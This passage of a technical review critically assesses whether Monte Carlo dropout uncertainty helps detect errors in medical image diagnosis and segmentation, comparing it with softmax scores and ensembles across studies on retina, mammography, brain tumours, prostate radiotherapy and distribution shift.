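To remove the training problem, Bernhardt and colleagues used one network design per dataset, always trained it with dropout, and turned dropout on at test time only for the MC dropout score. They compared the AUROC for error detection of nine scores on six datasets: colon tissue, kidney cells, organs on CT, pneumonia on chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, and the Kaggle retina photographs that Leibig had used.

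No method, including MC dropout and ensembles, consistently beat the softmax score. Two further network designs gave the same result. Ensembles did improve the diagnoses. On the retina photographs, for example, an ensemble of three networks had an AUC of 0.918 for detecting disease, against 0.899 for a single network with or without dropout passes. But the ensembles were not reliably better at ranking their remaining errors.

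The softmax baseline was hard to beat but not especially good. Its AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, so a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis looked more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one at least 75% of the time. However, Bernhardt and colleagues also measured the proportion of errors each score missed when it wrongly flagged 20% of the correct diagnoses, and they judged that proportion to be very high on most datasets.

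Averaging the dropout passes may prevent some errors, a benefit that AURC measures but AUROC does not. Jaeger and colleagues used AURC to compare confidence scores, mostly on everyday images. They used 50 passes for MC dropout and did not test ensembles. With a convolutional network, averaging the softmax scores of the dropout passes gave a lower (better) AURC than a single run on all six test sets that resembled the training data. The gains were mostly small. The largest relative gain was on microscope images of lymph-node tissue, where AURC fell from 0.0101 to 0.0069.

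The same method did badly with a vision transformer, a newer type of network, on tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Dropout raised the AURC from 0.063 to 0.304, which means the average error rate rose from about 6% to about 30%. Plain softmax did fairly well on this task.

Bungert and colleagues, from the same laboratory, ran this kind of test on four medical and biological tasks. The table gives the AURC as a percentage, and lower is better. The MC dropout score is again the softmax score averaged over the passes.

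| Task | Test images | Softmax | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Like the training images | 15.3 | 14.9 |
| Chest X-rays | From another source | 23.1 | 22.1 |
| Skin lesions | Like the training images | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| Skin lesions | From another clinic | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| Cell microscopy | Like the training images | 13.3 | 12.6 |
| Cell microscopy | Artificially degraded | 55.6 | 56.5 |
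| Lung nodules on CT | Like the training images | 6.69 | 5.80 |
| Lung nodules on CT | Unfamiliar types of nodule | 12.1 | 11.5 |

Bungert and colleagues found that averaged dropout scores were the best method overall. But the improvement on chest X-rays was less than half a percentage point, and the average error among accepted cases was still nearly 15%. They concluded that none of the methods could reliably prevent silent failures. The two scores agree to three digits in all the skin lesion tests, which suggests that the dropout passes in that network hardly differed from an ordinary run. On chest X-rays, dropout made the results worse when the team darkened the images and better when they brightened them.

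### Why the gain is small

With two classes, the entropy of a prediction depends only on how far the score is from 0.5, so ranking patients by the predictive entropy of the dropout passes is the same as ranking them by how close their average score is to 0.5. That average is usually close to the score from an ordinary run. If three patients score 0.98, 0.80 and 0.60 in an ordinary run, their averages might be 0.96, 0.77 and 0.59, which leaves the order unchanged. Dropout changes the ranking only when it moves one patient's score towards 0.5 much more than another's, as it did for the two voxels in the second section.

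The spread of the passes could still add information of its own, but the evidence for this is weak. In Jaeger's tests with a convolutional network, mutual information did worse than the average of the softmax scores on all six familiar test sets. On one of them, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it did worse than a single ordinary run (an AURC of 0.077 against 0.070). Hauke and colleagues got a small gain from the dropout spread on chest X-rays, about what one would expect from this evidence.

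Some published gains of MC dropout over softmax may also come from rounding error. Computers usually store softmax scores as 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. If the top class leads by 18 in raw score in one case and by 25 in another, both softmax scores round to exactly 1, and the two cases can no longer be ranked. Jaeger and colleagues found this rounding in up to 82% of a vision transformer's predictions, depending on the dataset. On one of the datasets, switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC of plain softmax from 0.86 to 0.95. Comparisons with MC dropout should therefore use 64-bit softmax, which takes almost no extra computation and might account for the entire gain.

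It is not certain why Leibig et al. found softmax worse than random referral. One possible reason is that their main comparison used the AUC on the patients who were not referred, which can fall even when referral removes errors, as it did on the Indian photographs. They blamed miscalibration, which is plausible for this use. If a network's scores are all shifted downwards, for example because most of its training photographs were healthy, its real borderline cases score 0.2 or 0.3, and a rule that refers scores near 0.5 picks the wrong patients.

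### Breast screening

The retina benchmarks judged each method by its accuracy on the cases it kept. A more recent breast screening study, by Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands (*Radiology*, August 2025), simulated the whole workflow, including the radiologists. The journal's publisher, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), gives the main figures in *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025).

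The study used 41,469 mammography examinations of 15,522 women in the Dutch screening programme, including 332 cancers found at screening and 34 that appeared between screening rounds. Dutch screening uses double reading, in which two radiologists read every examination. In the simulated strategy, a model gave each examination a probability of malignancy and an uncertainty. If the uncertainty was high, two radiologists read the examination as usual; otherwise, the model alone decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. The researchers chose the thresholds for probability and uncertainty on half of the women and tested them on the other half.

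The model decided 38% of the examinations alone. With this strategy, screening would have recalled 23.6 women and found 6.6 cancers per thousand, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 with double reading. The model's AUC was 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it was uncertain. Among the certain cases, it detected 85.4% of the cancers and the two radiologists detected 88.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model would have confidently missed only one cancer that screening had found, a very early one (ductal carcinoma in situ).

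*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a summary of the *Radiology* paper, reports that the team tried eight uncertainty scores. Some came from MC dropout passes and some directly from the model's probability, and the team calculated them either for the most suspicious region of the breast or for all regions. Three of the eight let the model take over some of the reading without harming the results. The team chose the entropy of the mean probability of malignancy in the most suspicious region.

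The name of this score doesn't make clear whether it was computed with dropout. If "mean" refers to the average over dropout passes, the best-performing score is the predictive entropy described in the second section. An earlier pilot, *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification to guide reading* (2024), did use a form of dropout that skips whole layers. Either way, scores that were simpler to compute did at least as well in the later study as the more demanding ones, so that study is better evidence for using uncertainty in screening than for using dropout to measure it.

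The summary also reports two comparisons for the 38%. If the model had read every mammogram alone, matching the radiologists' cancer detection would have meant recalling 52.8 women per thousand, more than twice as many as now. In a more conventional strategy, where radiologists read only the examinations with the highest malignancy scores, they would still have had 91% of the work. The second comparison may overstate the benefit of the uncertainty score, because the model can only clear women in the conventional strategy but can also recall them in Verboom's. About 19% of the recalled women would have been recalled without a radiologist's opinion. Verboom suggested that radiologists might look at those cases too, which would make the strategy more acceptable but add to their work.

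Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain score, which is reasonable because dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram. The reduction in radiologists' work would therefore be uneven, with older women more often getting a decision from software alone and younger women more often getting two radiologists.

All the examinations came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines, and the team did not measure reading time. A 38% cut in examinations may save less than 38% of the hours, because the easiest mammograms are probably the quickest to read. In an interview with AJMC (2025), Verboom said the numbers would not apply directly to other countries. In the United States, for example, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

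### The reader who is never wrong

A referral curve excludes the referred cases, so treating a rising curve as evidence of a safer clinic assumes that the human reader gets every referred case right.

Leibig's figures show how much depends on this. The model keeps 80% of the photographs and is right on 90% of them, and a reader decides the other 20%:

overall accuracy = 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × (reader's accuracy on the referred photographs)

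| Reader's accuracy on referred photographs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 92% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 75% | 87% |
| 60% | 84% |

The model alone scored 87% overall but 75% on the referred photographs, so referral helps only if the reader gets more than 75% of those right. A better model is harder for the reader to improve on. In Band's benchmark, MC dropout was right on about 84% of the US photographs in its uncertain half, so a specialist who got 80% of them right would have made the overall result worse.

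Specialists may well score below their usual standard on referred cases, since these are not a random sample. In Leibig's study, the photographs with uncertain predictions clustered around the line between healthy and diseased, where graders also disagree. Band and colleagues also say that some of the reference grades are wrong, so a specialist can grade a borderline eye correctly and still be marked wrong.

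The breast screening simulation made a weaker assumption. It used the radiologists' original decisions on the referred mammograms, including their mistakes, but still assumed that they would decide the same way in the new workflow, where they would see a different mix of cases. In this study the mix would have changed little, because cancer was about as common among the uncertain examinations (8.6 per thousand) as among the certain ones (9.8 per thousand). Retrospective curves cannot show whether people read a case differently once they know that software flagged it as uncertain.

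The curves also make referral look like less work for experts than it is. Band and colleagues give the example of a clinic whose experts can review at most 20% of patients, but they tabulate results for referral of 50% and 70%, where the differences between methods are easier to see. In Filos's benchmark, MC dropout was 5.2 percentage points more accurate than softmax on the remaining photographs when half the patients went to an expert, and 2.2 points more accurate when 30% did. The advantage should be smaller still for a clinic that refers 20%.

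## Does dropout uncertainty catch wrong outlines?

In diagnosis, dropout passes added little to the softmax score from an ordinary run. They can add more in segmentation, because every pass produces a complete outline and software can compare the outlines. Researchers use the passes to show a clinician which voxels are probably wrong and to decide whether a whole outline needs checking. The evidence is much stronger for whole outlines than for voxels.

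### Finding the wrong voxels

Two studies of brain tumours on MRI seem to contradict each other. Saumya B (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty–Error Correlation*, trained a U-Net on single MRI slices, ran it 50 times on each test slice, and compared the variance at each pixel with the network's errors. Across four versions of the network trained with differently altered images, Pearson's correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits the relationship, was 0.30 to 0.38. Spearman's, which uses only the order of the values, was 0.11 to 0.12. Along the edge of the predicted tumour, both were below 0.05. But Wong and colleagues found voxel AUROCs of about 0.97, which is close to perfect, for both of their 3D networks.

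Much of the gap comes from the choice of measure. Tumour made up about 1.66% of the pixels in Saumya B's training images, and the published precision and recall imply that the networks got only about 0.6% of pixels wrong. A rank correlation with something so rare can't be high, even for an excellent uncertainty map. If no two pixels have the same uncertainty, the two measures are linked by a formula:

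Spearman correlation = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3 × e × (1 − e))

where e is the share of pixels that the network gets wrong. With e at 0.006, a perfect map would score only 0.13. The reported 0.11 to 0.12 therefore corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.93, not far from Wong's figure. The conversion is approximate, because Saumya B averaged the correlations over images and many background pixels probably tie at a variance near zero.

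That doesn't make the map a good guide for someone correcting an outline. Suppose a slice has 100,000 pixels, of which 600 are wrong, and a map highlights 1,500 pixels, including 300 of the wrong ones. Its Pearson correlation with the errors is 0.31, about what Saumya B found. Four out of five highlighted pixels are correctly segmented, and half of the errors are not highlighted. The AUROC looks better because most of its comparisons involve easy background pixels.

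At the tumour's edge, the weak correlation is a real failure, because errors are common enough there for a good map to score highly. If a quarter of the edge pixels are wrong, a perfect map would have a Spearman correlation of 0.75. The highest value Saumya B found was 0.045, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.53 at that error rate, so the variance hardly helps to tell which edge pixels are wrong.

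Saumya B suggests that entropy or mutual information might do better at the edge. Predictive entropy probably would not, because the average probability crosses 0.5 at the edge of the predicted outline, so entropy is near its maximum all along it. The test also covered only the predicted edge, so it left out the true edge of any tumour tissue that the network missed. The 3,064 slices came from 233 patients, and the paper does not mention keeping each patient's slices in the same set. If slices from one patient were in both the training and test sets, the network would make fewer errors in the test than on new patients.

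Results also depend on which part of the tumour a study examines. Wong's second network had a high AUROC but was badly overconfident about the enhancing tumour. It also outlined that part much worse than the first network, with an average Dice score of 0.714 against 0.918, and its average entropy there was 0.054 against 0.336. The enhancing tumour is so small that errors in it barely affect a figure dominated by the rest of the scan. The 0.918 may be too high. The first network came already trained, and its developers report 0.79 on an earlier edition of the same public collection. Later editions reuse earlier patients, so the network may have trained on some of the 126 test patients.

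### Correcting one patient's outline

Jungo, Balsiger and Reyes (2020), in *Analyzing the Quality and Challenges of Uncertainty Estimations for Brain Tumor Segmentation*, examined whether uncertain voxels coincide with wrong ones. They trained on 100 patients, tested on 160, and compared 12 set-ups, including an ensemble of ten networks and four set-ups with MC dropout. For each set-up, they chose the uncertainty threshold that worked best on separate validation patients, then calculated the Dice score between the uncertain and wrong voxels.

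For the whole tumour, this overlap was very similar for an ordinary run (0.427), the same network with dropout passes (0.433) and the ensemble (0.436). If the uncertain region and the wrong region are the same size, an overlap of 0.43 means that 57% of the voxels marked uncertain are correctly labelled and 57% of the errors are not marked uncertain.

Averaging the passes improved accuracy when the dropout rate was high. With a rate of 0.5 before every shrinking step and after every enlarging step of the U-Net, averaging raised the mean whole-tumour Dice score from 0.817 in an ordinary run to 0.874. But a network with a rate of only 0.05 reached 0.869 in an ordinary run, so averaging mostly recovered accuracy lost to the heavy dropout.

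Jungo and colleagues also found that the probabilities were well calibrated when they pooled all the voxels, but for each of the three tumour regions, they were well calibrated in fewer than 40% of patients. For the enhancing tumour, the network was overconfident in 41% of patients and underconfident in 21%. A clinician who sees 70% on a map cannot tell whether that figure is too high, too low or about right for the patient.

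MC dropout does not seem to improve calibration reliably. Mehrtash, Wells and colleagues (2019) studied calibration on several datasets in *Confidence Calibration and Predictive Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Medical Image Segmentation*. According to Saumya B's summary, dropout improved calibration inconsistently and ensembles did better. In *Post Training Uncertainty Calibration of Deep Networks For Medical Image Segmentation*, Rousseau, Becker and colleagues (2020) compared dropout with simpler methods that adjust a network's probabilities after training. On brain tumours and strokes, these methods were competitive with MC dropout in every case. They improved average calibration, but calibration still varied about as much from patient to patient.

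Some researchers grade a voxel uncertainty map by deleting the uncertain voxels and checking whether the Dice score of the remaining ones rises. This can favour a map that marks many voxels as uncertain. *Asymmetric Ensemble of Asymmetric U-Net Models for Brain Tumor Segmentation* compares a deep ensemble with MC dropout this way on 125 patients, averaging over many thresholds. The remaining voxels had a whole-tumour Dice score of 0.970 with the ensemble and 0.965 with dropout. But the ensemble also discarded more correctly outlined tumour, and on a combined score that penalises this, dropout scored higher, at 0.925 to 0.909.

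### From a map to one number

To flag a whole case, software has to condense an uncertainty map of millions of values into one score. A simple average over the scan mostly reflects the size of the tumour. Even a good outline has a thin shell of uncertain voxels around it, because the exact edge is ambiguous, and a larger tumour has a larger shell.

A scan of a million voxels might contain a round tumour 20 voxels in radius that the network outlines correctly. The tumour's surface has about 5,000 voxels. If each has an entropy of 0.8 bits and all other voxels have none, the scan's average entropy is 0.0040 bits. Another scan of the same size might contain a tumour only 5 voxels in radius, with the network completely undecided about all of its roughly 520 voxels. Each of those has an entropy of 1 bit, so under the same assumption the average is 0.0005 bits. Average entropy is therefore eight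 times as high for the correct outline as for the tumour the network is undecided about.

In Jungo's data, an outline counted as a failure if its Dice score was below the average agreement between human experts. Average uncertainty separated failures from successes about as well as guessing. For the enhancing tumour it did worse than guessing, so the more uncertain outlines tended to be the better ones. This is probably because large tumours are easier to outline well and have larger shells of uncertainty around their edges.

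There are several ways to reduce the bias:

- *Masking the border* leaves out a strip of voxels along the predicted edge, so that only uncertainty elsewhere counts.
- *Weighting by distance* counts uncertainty more the farther it lies from the edge.
- *Taking the worst patch* slides a small cube over the scan and keeps the value of its most uncertain position.
- *A learned model* takes many features of the map and predicts the Dice score from them, using past cases with known outlines.

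Jungo and colleagues got their best results from a learned model with 102 automatically calculated features. One of the two most useful was how closely the uncertain region resembled a solid ball. With a good outline, one would expect the uncertainty to form a thin shell around the tumour, which is very unlike a ball because its surface is large for its volume. Solid patches of uncertainty suggest a more serious problem. Nearly all the uncertainty methods did about equally well once such a model produced the scores, so the method of condensing the uncertainty map into a score mattered more than whether the map came from dropout.

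Average entropy can still help decide which patients' outlines to check first. Wong and colleagues sorted their 126 patients into quarters by entropy, using the better network. The median Dice score for the whole tumour was 0.925 in the most certain quarter and 0.835 in the least certain, although an outline scoring 0.835 may be acceptable. The weaker network's entropy was a poorer guide. In one of its worst cases, with a Dice score of 0.552, the average entropy was only about three times that of a good case, and the uncertainty was not where the main error was.

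### Counting lesions in multiple sclerosis

In multiple sclerosis, the number of lesions in the brain matters as much as their outlines, because a new lesion can mean that the disease is active. Nair, Precup and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Uncertainty Measures in Deep Networks for Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Detection*, therefore gave each lesion its own score. They used MRI scans from 1,064 patients, tested on 251 scans, and ran 10 passes on each. For a lesion l made of voxels with uncertainties u, the score was:

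U(l) = sum over the lesion's voxels of log(u)

The study rescaled the uncertainty scores to run from 0 to 1 and removed the lesions with the highest scores. Removing only the most uncertain 2% improved the results on the remaining lesions at every threshold for calling a voxel a lesion. The gain came from small lesions of 3 to 10 voxels, which made up 40% of the total and caused most of the errors. Results got slightly worse for medium and large lesions, because the network made few mistakes there and the filter removed real lesions.

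The formula favours large lesions by design. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so each extra voxel usually lowers the score. If every voxel has an uncertainty of 0.5, a lesion of 5 voxels scores about −3.5 and a lesion of 100 voxels about −69, so the large one counts as far more certain even though its voxels are no more certain. Nair and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because many neighbouring voxels are stronger evidence of a lesion. But removing uncertain lesions then partly means removing small ones. Nair and colleagues do not compare their score with a ranking by size alone, which was a strong alternative in Hémon's tests on organs and bones.

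Nair and colleagues' four uncertainty measures, one of which the network learned to predict directly, ranked the lesions in nearly the same order. The researchers suggest that the different formulas may add no new information. *Novel structural-scale uncertainty measures and error retention curves* (2022), on the same disease, calculates lesion scores directly from the lesions' structure rather than from voxel uncertainties.

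### Comparing the outlines from different passes

Roy, Conjeti and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian QuickNAT*, also worked with whole structures. Their network outlines 33 parts of the brain on MRI. They added dropout at a rate of 0.2 after every encoder and decoder block and ran 15 passes. For each structure they calculated four scores:

- the average voxel entropy inside the outline;
- the variation in volume, which is the standard deviation of the structure's volume over the passes, divided by its mean;
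- the pairwise Dice, which is the average Dice score over every pair of passes;
- the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of voxels that all passes include, divided by the number that at least one pass includes.

Suppose three passes each mark 100 voxels. The first and second share 90, the first and third share 80, and the second and third share 85. The pairwise Dice is the average of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, which is 0.85. If 78 voxels are in all three outlines, then 123 are in at least one, so the IoU is 78 ÷ 123 = 0.63.

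Both scores avoid the main problem with averaging an uncertainty map because they divide by the size of the structure, ignore the background, and count a voxel's uncertainty only if it is large enough to change the outline. They also need far less storage. According to Roy and colleagues, the probability map from one pass takes up about 2 gigabytes, while the finished outline takes up about 200 kilobytes.

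They compared each score with the true Dice score on four sets of scans. The table gives the absolute value of each correlation.

| Test scans | Average Dice score | Entropy | Volume variation | Pairwise Dice | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 from the same collection as the training scans | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 29, about half from people with Alzheimer's disease | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
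| 13 from children with psychiatric disorders | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 18 with low resolution and poor contrast | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

These correlations may make the scores look better at finding bad scans than they are. The analysis treats every structure in every scan as a separate point, and some structures are harder to outline than others in every patient. A score that was always low for a tiny structure and high for a large one would correlate with Dice but give no information about a particular patient. The real scans also included no failed outlines, which Roy and colleagues defined as those with a Dice score below 0.5, so they added artificial noise to produce failures. At the strongest noise level, the average Dice score fell from 0.88 to 0.37 and the average IoU from 0.88 to 0.22.

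IoU was close to the true Dice score in all four sets, and Roy and colleagues recommend it as a stand-in. But the match depends on their settings, because IoU falls as passes are added. Each new pass can only shrink the area that all passes share and enlarge the area that at least one includes. Pairwise Dice doesn't drift this way, so it is easier to keep the same threshold when the number of passes changes.

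Scores based on the Dice overlap between dropout passes can all fail to flag a missed tumour. If every pass returns an empty outline, Dice becomes 0 ÷ 0, and the software needs a rule for that case. If the rule counts two empty outlines as perfect agreement, a completely missed tumour gets the highest possible confidence.

Roy and colleagues also used the scores without human review. In a study of 1,112 people, about half of them with autism, they gave uncertain outlines less weight when comparing brain volumes. The weighted analysis found the same associations with autism as an earlier large study, whereas the unweighted analysis found only the one for the amygdala. For research on thousands of scans, this may be a good alternative to discarding doubtful ones, but it doesn't help a patient whose outline is wrong.

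### A benchmark on six tasks

Most of these studies tested one organ and one way of condensing the uncertainty map into a score. Zenk and colleagues compared many methods on six tasks, most of which included test scans that differed from the training scans.

| Task | Training scans | Similar test scans | Different test scans | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, MRI | 235 | 50 | 50 | More slow-growing tumours |
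| Heart, MRI | 190 | 60 | 390 | Other scanner manufacturers |
| Prostate, MRI | 26 | 6 | 86 | Other hospitals |
| Covid-19 lesions, CT | 160 | 39 | 70 | Other hospitals |
| Kidney tumour, CT | 367 | 122 | 0 | Nothing |
| Brain tumour, single slices | 939 | 313 | 1,252 | Artificial image faults |

They trained 25 U-Nets for each task, using five random seeds on each of five splits of the training data. MC dropout used 10 passes, or 5 for kidney tumours to reduce computation, and each ensemble had five networks. They tried methods based on an uncertainty map (average entropy, border masking, the worst patch and learned models) and three methods that don't use one. The first of these three is a separate network that takes a scan and its outline and predicts the Dice score. The second, the Mahalanobis method, measures how far the segmentation network's internal features for a scan lie from those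 for the training scans. The third checks whether the outline has a plausible shape.

The next table gives the main AURC results as percentages (lower is better). A value of 11.3 means that the accepted outlines had a Dice score of about 0.89, averaged over all possible thresholds.

| Method | Brain | Heart | Prostate | Covid-19 | Kidney | Brain slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run, average entropy | 20.1 | 14.8 | 27.3 | 36.5 | 16.1 | 15.1 |
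| Ordinary run, border masked | 15.6 | 12.9 | 26.9 | 35.0 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| Ordinary run, worst patch | 16.4 | 14.3 | 27.7 | 38.4 | 14.0 | 14.1 |
| Ordinary run, learned model with five simple features | 12.3 | 13.1 | 38.8 | 27.2 | 11.5 | 10.7 |
| Ordinary run, network that predicts Dice | 11.5 | 13.4 | 31.9 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| Ordinary run, Mahalanobis | 15.3 | 15.0 | 33.7 | 28.5 | 15.1 | 13.3 |
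| MC dropout, average entropy | 20.1 | 14.7 | 26.6 | 36.3 | 15.8 | 10.1 |
| MC dropout, pairwise Dice | 11.3 | 12.8 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| Ensemble, average entropy | 16.6 | 13.8 | 23.4 | 33.1 | 14.3 | 8.9 |
| Ensemble, pairwise Dice | 10.5 | 11.8 | 23.0 | 24.0 | 8.4 | 7.6 |

Ensembles with pairwise Dice came first on every task, and MC dropout with pairwise Dice was a close second overall. With average entropy, dropout barely helped, improving on an ordinary run by at most 0.7 points on the five 3D tasks. With pairwise Dice, the same passes cut the AURC from 20.1 to 11.3 for brain tumours and from 15.8 to 8.9 for kidney tumours. The final outlines are the same with either dropout score, so the whole improvement comes from comparing the passes' outlines instead of averaging their entropy. An ordinary run gives only one outline, so pairwise Dice can't be computed for it.

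Dropout's advantage over single-run methods was less consistent. The network that predicts Dice came within 0.2 points of dropout on brain tumours and 0.9 on kidney tumours, but it did much worse on the prostate and Covid-19 scans, where the training scans were few or very different from the test scans. The learned models also performed very badly on the prostate, where Zenk and colleagues had only 26 labelled scans to train them on. Pairwise Dice still worked there, probably because it has no parameters to train.

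The ensemble's lead over dropout was between 0.5 and 1.8 points, and part of it came from better outlines. On the prostate and kidney tasks, pairwise Dice followed the true Dice score slightly more closely with dropout than with the ensemble (rank correlations of 0.84 against 0.81, and 0.77 against 0.75). Zenk and colleagues have no firm explanation for why earlier studies by Hoebel and colleagues found dropout ahead of ensembles. They recommend dropout when there isn't enough computing power to train several networks. *Reliable Radiologic Skeletal Muscle Area Assessment* describes a project on muscle loss in cancer patients that instead used an ensemble to pick out doubtful measurements. The team tried dropout on only one group of patients because it agreed slightly less well with the reference outlines and took more computation per scan.

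The benchmark measured errors with the Dice score, which could have favored pairwise Dice. Zenk and colleagues repeated the analysis with a measure of the distance between the predicted and true surfaces, and the ranking of the methods changed little.

The Mahalanobis method recognised scans from an unfamiliar source best on most tasks, but it was mediocre at finding bad outlines. On the heart it did slightly worse than the average entropy of an ordinary run.

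Disagreement also fails to reveal a mistake that every outline shares. In a kidney example from Zenk and colleagues, the ensemble marked an extra kidney and masses outside the kidneys. Its members agreed on the wrong region, so the pairwise Dice was high and gave no warning of the failure. Dropout passes come from a single trained network, so they share even more mistakes and are unlikely to do better on such a case. Disagreement was more useful in the prostate example, where some test scans showed a coil inside the rectum that none of the training scans had. The outlines of those scans were very wrong, but they also varied a lot between networks.

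### Prostate radiotherapy

*Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection* (Van Lente, Pluim and colleagues, 2026) tested MC dropout on a task where a quick guide to errors would be especially useful. Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden treats prostate cancer with a machine that combines an MRI scanner and a radiotherapy beam. At each session, staff scan the patient, update the outlines and adapt the treatment plan while the patient lies on the table.

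The team trained a U-Net to outline the prostate, bladder and rectum, and ran 50 passes. The network learned its own dropout rates, which averaged 0.09. On 65 test scans from 10 patients, Dice scores averaged 0.857 for the prostate, 0.948 for the bladder and 0.866 for the rectum. At least 70% of the wrong pixels had an uncertainty above 0.10, while at least 97% of the correct ones were at 0.05 or below.

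They then split the pixels into a certain and an uncertain group and calculated the Dice score in each. At the highest threshold, 0.36, the certain pixels scored 0.87, 0.96 and 0.88 for the three organs, and the uncertain ones 0.06, 0.04 and 0.01. This looks like an almost perfect separation, but the formula largely guarantees it. For each organ, the team used only that organ's term of the predictive entropy:

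uncertainty = −p̄ × ln(p̄)

where p̄ is the average probability that the pixel belongs to the organ. This term peaks at 0.37, when p̄ is about 0.37, and exceeds 0.36 only when p̄ is between about 0.30 and 0.45. The network almost always assigns such a pixel to something else. The uncertain group therefore contains hardly any pixels that the network marked as the organ, and without those the Dice score has to be near zero. A pixel with a probability of 0.60 is also doubtful, but it scores only 0.31 and lands in the certain group. Using the entropy over all the classes would avoid this lopsidedness.

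The scores for the certain pixels are only about one point higher than the scores for all pixels, so setting aside the uncertain pixels at that threshold removed few of the errors. A lower threshold would catch more errors, but it would also highlight more of the organs' borders, where some uncertainty is normal. In one example map, the whole prostate is uncertain and the outline is partly wrong, but in another the rectum stands out just as much and its outline is good.

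The team also ran the network on scans of 10 healthy volunteers, made with a different MRI sequence. The Dice scores fell to 0.646 for the prostate, 0.783 for the bladder and 0.637 for the rectum. The average mutual information separated all of these scans from the patients' scans, which would be enough to stop staff from using the network on the wrong kind of image. But the volunteers differed from the patients in anatomy as well as scan type, and 10 people are too few to show how the method would handle subtler differences.

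One physicist corrected all the reference outlines for the patients and drew those for the volunteers, so the study can't show whether the uncertain borders are also where experts disagree. Van Lente and colleagues also left it to a future study to measure whether highlighting uncertain areas makes corrections faster, which is the main reason to want it while a patient is waiting on the table.

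## Does it still work at a new hospital or on different patients?

In the prostate study, the uncertainty scores separated the patients' scans from scans that used a different MRI sequence. Differences between hospitals are usually subtler than a change of sequence.

Distribution shift is a difference between the training images and those the network processes in use. Scanners and their settings are a common cause. The three collections of lung CT scans in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures* (González, Gotkowski and colleagues, 2022) had average slice spacings of 4.8, 8.0 and 1.0 mm. MRI varies even more, because hospitals have no common scale for brightness. Patient movement and metal implants cause artefacts. The mix of diseases can change, as can the patients' age, sex and anatomy. A shift can also develop within one hospital over the years. Some of the measured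 loss of accuracy may come from the reference outlines, since experts in one place draw larger outlines than those in another.

Flags matter most when errors rise. In the first section's example, 60 of 80 errors were in flagged scans and 20 were missed. If errors double to 160 at a new hospital, 140 must be in flagged scans to keep the number missed at 20. But dropout passes can all give the same wrong answer about something the training set lacked, as they did across the gap in the toy curves.

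### Simulated scan faults

Researchers can study shifts by damaging good scans on purpose. *Testing the Trust* (Carannante, Bouaynaya and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and Bayesian segmentation models this way on several datasets. The models behaved alike on clean or mildly damaged images but diverged as the damage got worse. Under severe damage, models that learn uncertainty during training and pass it through the network tended to stay more accurate, and their uncertainty followed their errors more closely. MC dropout doesn't obviously belong in that group, since it trains the network in the ordinary way and measures the spread of its predictions afterwards.

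*Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* tests dropout itself on brain scans of 60 simulated patients. The network had dropout at a rate of 0.1 in its deeper layers and ran 30 passes on each slice. The uncertainty score was the average entropy over the slice, and a segmentation counted as a failure if its Dice score was below 0.65. The table gives results for 120 slices containing tumour, at the middle of five levels of damage.

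| Fault | Average Dice score | AUROC for finding failed slices |
|---|---|---|
| Changed contrast | 0.205 | 0.992 |
| Random noise | 0.911 | 0.843 |
| Blanked-out patches | 0.793 | 0.293 |
| Motion blur | 0.948 | 0.252 |
| Low resolution | 0.932 | 0.160 |
| Out-of-focus blur | 0.948 | 0.109 |

An AUROC of 0.109 means that a failed slice looked more uncertain than a good one only 11% of the time, so flags would mostly have picked out the good slices. The blur figures rest on at most 17 failures among the 120 slices, since the average Dice was 0.948. Blanked-out patches probably caused more failures, and the ranking was still worse than chance. The best result is the least useful because the average Dice there was only 0.205. At least two thirds of the slices must have failed, and staff would notice that without flags.

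The rankings were probably reversed for the same reason that average entropy was a poor score for whole tumours. A small tumour has a short edge, so its slice has little entropy. Blur or a blank patch can erase such a tumour, and the network then confidently marks nothing. Pairwise Dice might have done better, but the study did not test it.

The same study reports that averaging over passes raised the Dice score under noise from 0.486 in an ordinary run to 0.911. But the 0.486 comes from all 400 test slices, and the 0.911 from only 120 that contain tumour. About 47% of the slices in the simulated cohort contain tumour. A network that outlined those well but marked a speck of false tumour on every empty slice would score about 0.45 overall, so the difference in slices could produce a gap this large without any benefit from dropout. The failure test also left out the empty slices, so it can't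 show whether uncertainty flags false tumours on them.

### Real scans from elsewhere

Musah, Kalaiwo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound*, trained a network on one public collection of breast ultrasound images and tested it on 256 cases from another, where its Dice score was 0.486. A network of the same design trained on the second collection scored 0.773 there.

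The dropout passes gave little sign of the problem. Average predictive entropy was 0.009 nats, and the median was near zero. For a two-class pixel, entropy in nats is at least 1.39 times the probability of the less likely class, so that average implies an expected error rate of at most 0.65%, but the actual rate was 4%. An ensemble of five networks was about as accurate and had an average entropy of 0.021, which implies an error rate of at most 1.5%, so it was also badly overconfident, though less so. Musah and colleagues say that uncertainty rose on the outside images, but they give no figures from familiar images for comparison.

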